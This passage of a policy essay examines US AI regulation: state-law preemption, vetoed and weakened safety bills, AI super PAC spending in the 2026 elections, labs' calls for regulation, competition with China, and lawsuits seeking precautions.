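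The CCIA, a technology industry trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to freezing state laws even for three years, which he told a panel is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

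### Does money govern the regulator too?

Regulation won't solve Roose's problem if the labs' money also controls the people who write the rules. California's SB 1047 is the usual example. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down models that were very expensive to train, and forbidden them to release any such model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

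Newsom said the bill could give people a false sense of security, because it selected models by cost and size when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That is a respectable reason, and nobody has shown that money changed his mind. But a year later he signed SB 53, by the same author, which mainly requires disclosure. In New York, the legislature's version of the RAISE Act prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models, but the version the governor accepted dropped that ban. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the old law. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). All three states ended up without the rules that could have delayed companies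 the most.

Europe is a partial exception. The New York Review of Books reports that lobbyists for OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others spent more than €100 million in one year trying to make the EU's rules voluntary. Altman also threatened to withdraw from Europe. The EU passed a binding law anyway, and OpenAI stayed.

In the United States the companies also spend money on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million and supports a single national framework for AI. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed it. A rival network, Public First, favours stricter safeguards. Its advocacy arm had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80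 million* (2026).

Anthropic has given that advocacy arm $40 million in two donations, the second announced in July (Anthropic, 2026), and says the money cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction has limited effect because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections. Of this, they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. Bores lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News). If the two counts are comparable, the side supporting him spent about $13 million, so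 it is too simple to say that the industry bought his defeat.

Both networks then largely withdrew. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge links this withdrawal to public anger over data centres and jobs. Brockman dropped a planned further donation of $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The largest late expenditure was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Two Republican House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed with more than $500,000 each also lost.

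| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 2026 | Bores's defeat; Jared Moskowitz re-elected in Florida | Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina; Scott Wiener elected in California |
| Failures in 2026 | Graham and most other competitive candidates | Bores; several Republicans |

Public First sent $3 million to supporters of Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. He will now be able to propose similar rules in Congress.

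Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First is not a neutral judge, and the Republicans it backed also lost. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted $74.7 million spent by crypto and AI committees on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the twelve competitive races called by the day after the election. Her totals combine the two industries, so they don't measure the effect of AI money alone. Democrats also did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI was a minor issue.

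Still, the elections are evidence against a simple account of capture. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Most of the complaints were about electricity, water and jobs, so voters were not necessarily asking for slower training, but a lab that cannot build data centres will eventually train more slowly.

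However, the industry may not need to win elections, because labs are free to set their own pace as long as Congress does nothing, and delaying a law is much cheaper than passing one. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, told Wired that Leading the Future had tried to frighten legislators out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". If she is right, the group's greatest effect would be to keep legislators from introducing bills.

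### When labs ask for rules

The labs say they want regulation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order on frontier models that Trump signed in June 2026, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for safety frameworks developed through "democratic institutions". The columnist Michael Hiltzik agrees that governments should regulate AI but objects to the system the big AI companies have proposed, which the Los Angeles Times's summary of his column calls "tantamount to self-regulation".

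This is a fair description of the White House accord, whose signatories promise to control themselves and face no penalty if they don't. It fits Anthropic's proposals less well. The company wants governments to check its safety claims, fine it for unsafe practices and "ultimately have a way to slow or block" the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. A company that wanted only the appearance of regulation would be unlikely to ask for these powers.

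But Anthropic asks only for a power over the release of models, not for one to halt their training or internal use, though Amodei's greatest fear is of models that help to build their successors. Large labs can also afford audits more easily than new competitors can, which is the suspicion behind Andreessen's talk of Baptists and bootleggers. One test of the labs' sincerity would be whether they still support a bill once it includes a provision that would delay their own next model.

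### Governments that want speed

A government that can set the pace of AI might choose to speed it up. In late September 2026, a few days before he signed the accord, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration had spent the previous year trying to remove state AI rules. But in June it held back two of Anthropic's models, so it has not always acted to speed AI up.

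The most common argument for speed is competition with China. In 2024 Trump told Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz that "if we don't win, then China wins", according to The New York Review of Books. If the United States slows down alone, people whom Americans trust even less may still build a dangerous model.

The strength of this argument depends on the length of the delay. If the best Chinese models are at most 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, a 90-day wait would leave the leading labs ahead. Gan's common rule would add more than four years, so it would make no sense without China's agreement. Restrictions on chip exports could lengthen the American lead and allow more time for caution, which is one reason to favour both, as Anthropic does.

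The administration has not always put the race with China first. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues reported that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China, and Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips there. But it is hard to argue that a short delay for safety would lose America too much ground to China while its government approves sales that would help China catch up. The approvals seem to have had more to do with money than with strategy.

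An official who can suspend a model for safety can also threaten to suspend one for other reasons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what a government may do to a lab that refuses it. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. If the criteria for suspending a model are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether an official acted for safety or for another reason. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce this danger but not remove it.

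### Do regulators know enough?

Regulators depend on the labs for most of what they know. They cannot judge whether six weeks of testing is enough unless they can see the tests. The best-informed people usually work for the companies, at salaries no agency can match. Several proposals try to narrow this gap in knowledge. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to test and verify models. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma, who co-wrote the 2023 call for top-down regulation, would license AI engineers as states license doctors, so that the profession could discipline people who took reckless risks.

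In 2024 the US Supreme Court made it harder for the government to regulate AI by ending the courts' general practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A new AI agency could therefore expect judges to question its interpretation of any vague instruction from Congress. Legislators would have to be more precise, but precise rules about AI go out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a more efficient method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer.

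The labs also know too little about their models, which weakens the objection that governments are too ignorant to set the pace. OpenAI misjudged the early warnings of the Hugging Face attack. An agency could have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to want the tests to continue. An agency could also require a delay without fully understanding a model, just as officials can close a bridge until engineers have finished inspecting it.

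### Asking a court to order precautions

People who don't want to wait for Congress can sue. According to Moran's report on Anthropic's listing, a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Such a case is attractive because a court can order a company to take precautions before a disaster, whereas an ordinary claim for damages comes afterwards.

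The obstacles are serious. In federal court, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury to themselves that has happened or is about to happen, and a small chance that everyone dies does not clearly qualify. A judge who accepted that it did would still have to decide how much testing is enough, with less technical help than an agency has. Members of Congress have proposed claims that would be easier to bring but cover a narrower problem. Crowell & Moring notes that bills from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy in the Senate, and from Trahan in the House, would let people hold the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. These bills would help hacking victims but could not stop a model that had not yet hurt anyone.

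Even a lawsuit that fails can force a lab to reveal how it makes decisions, as Musk's case against OpenAI did.
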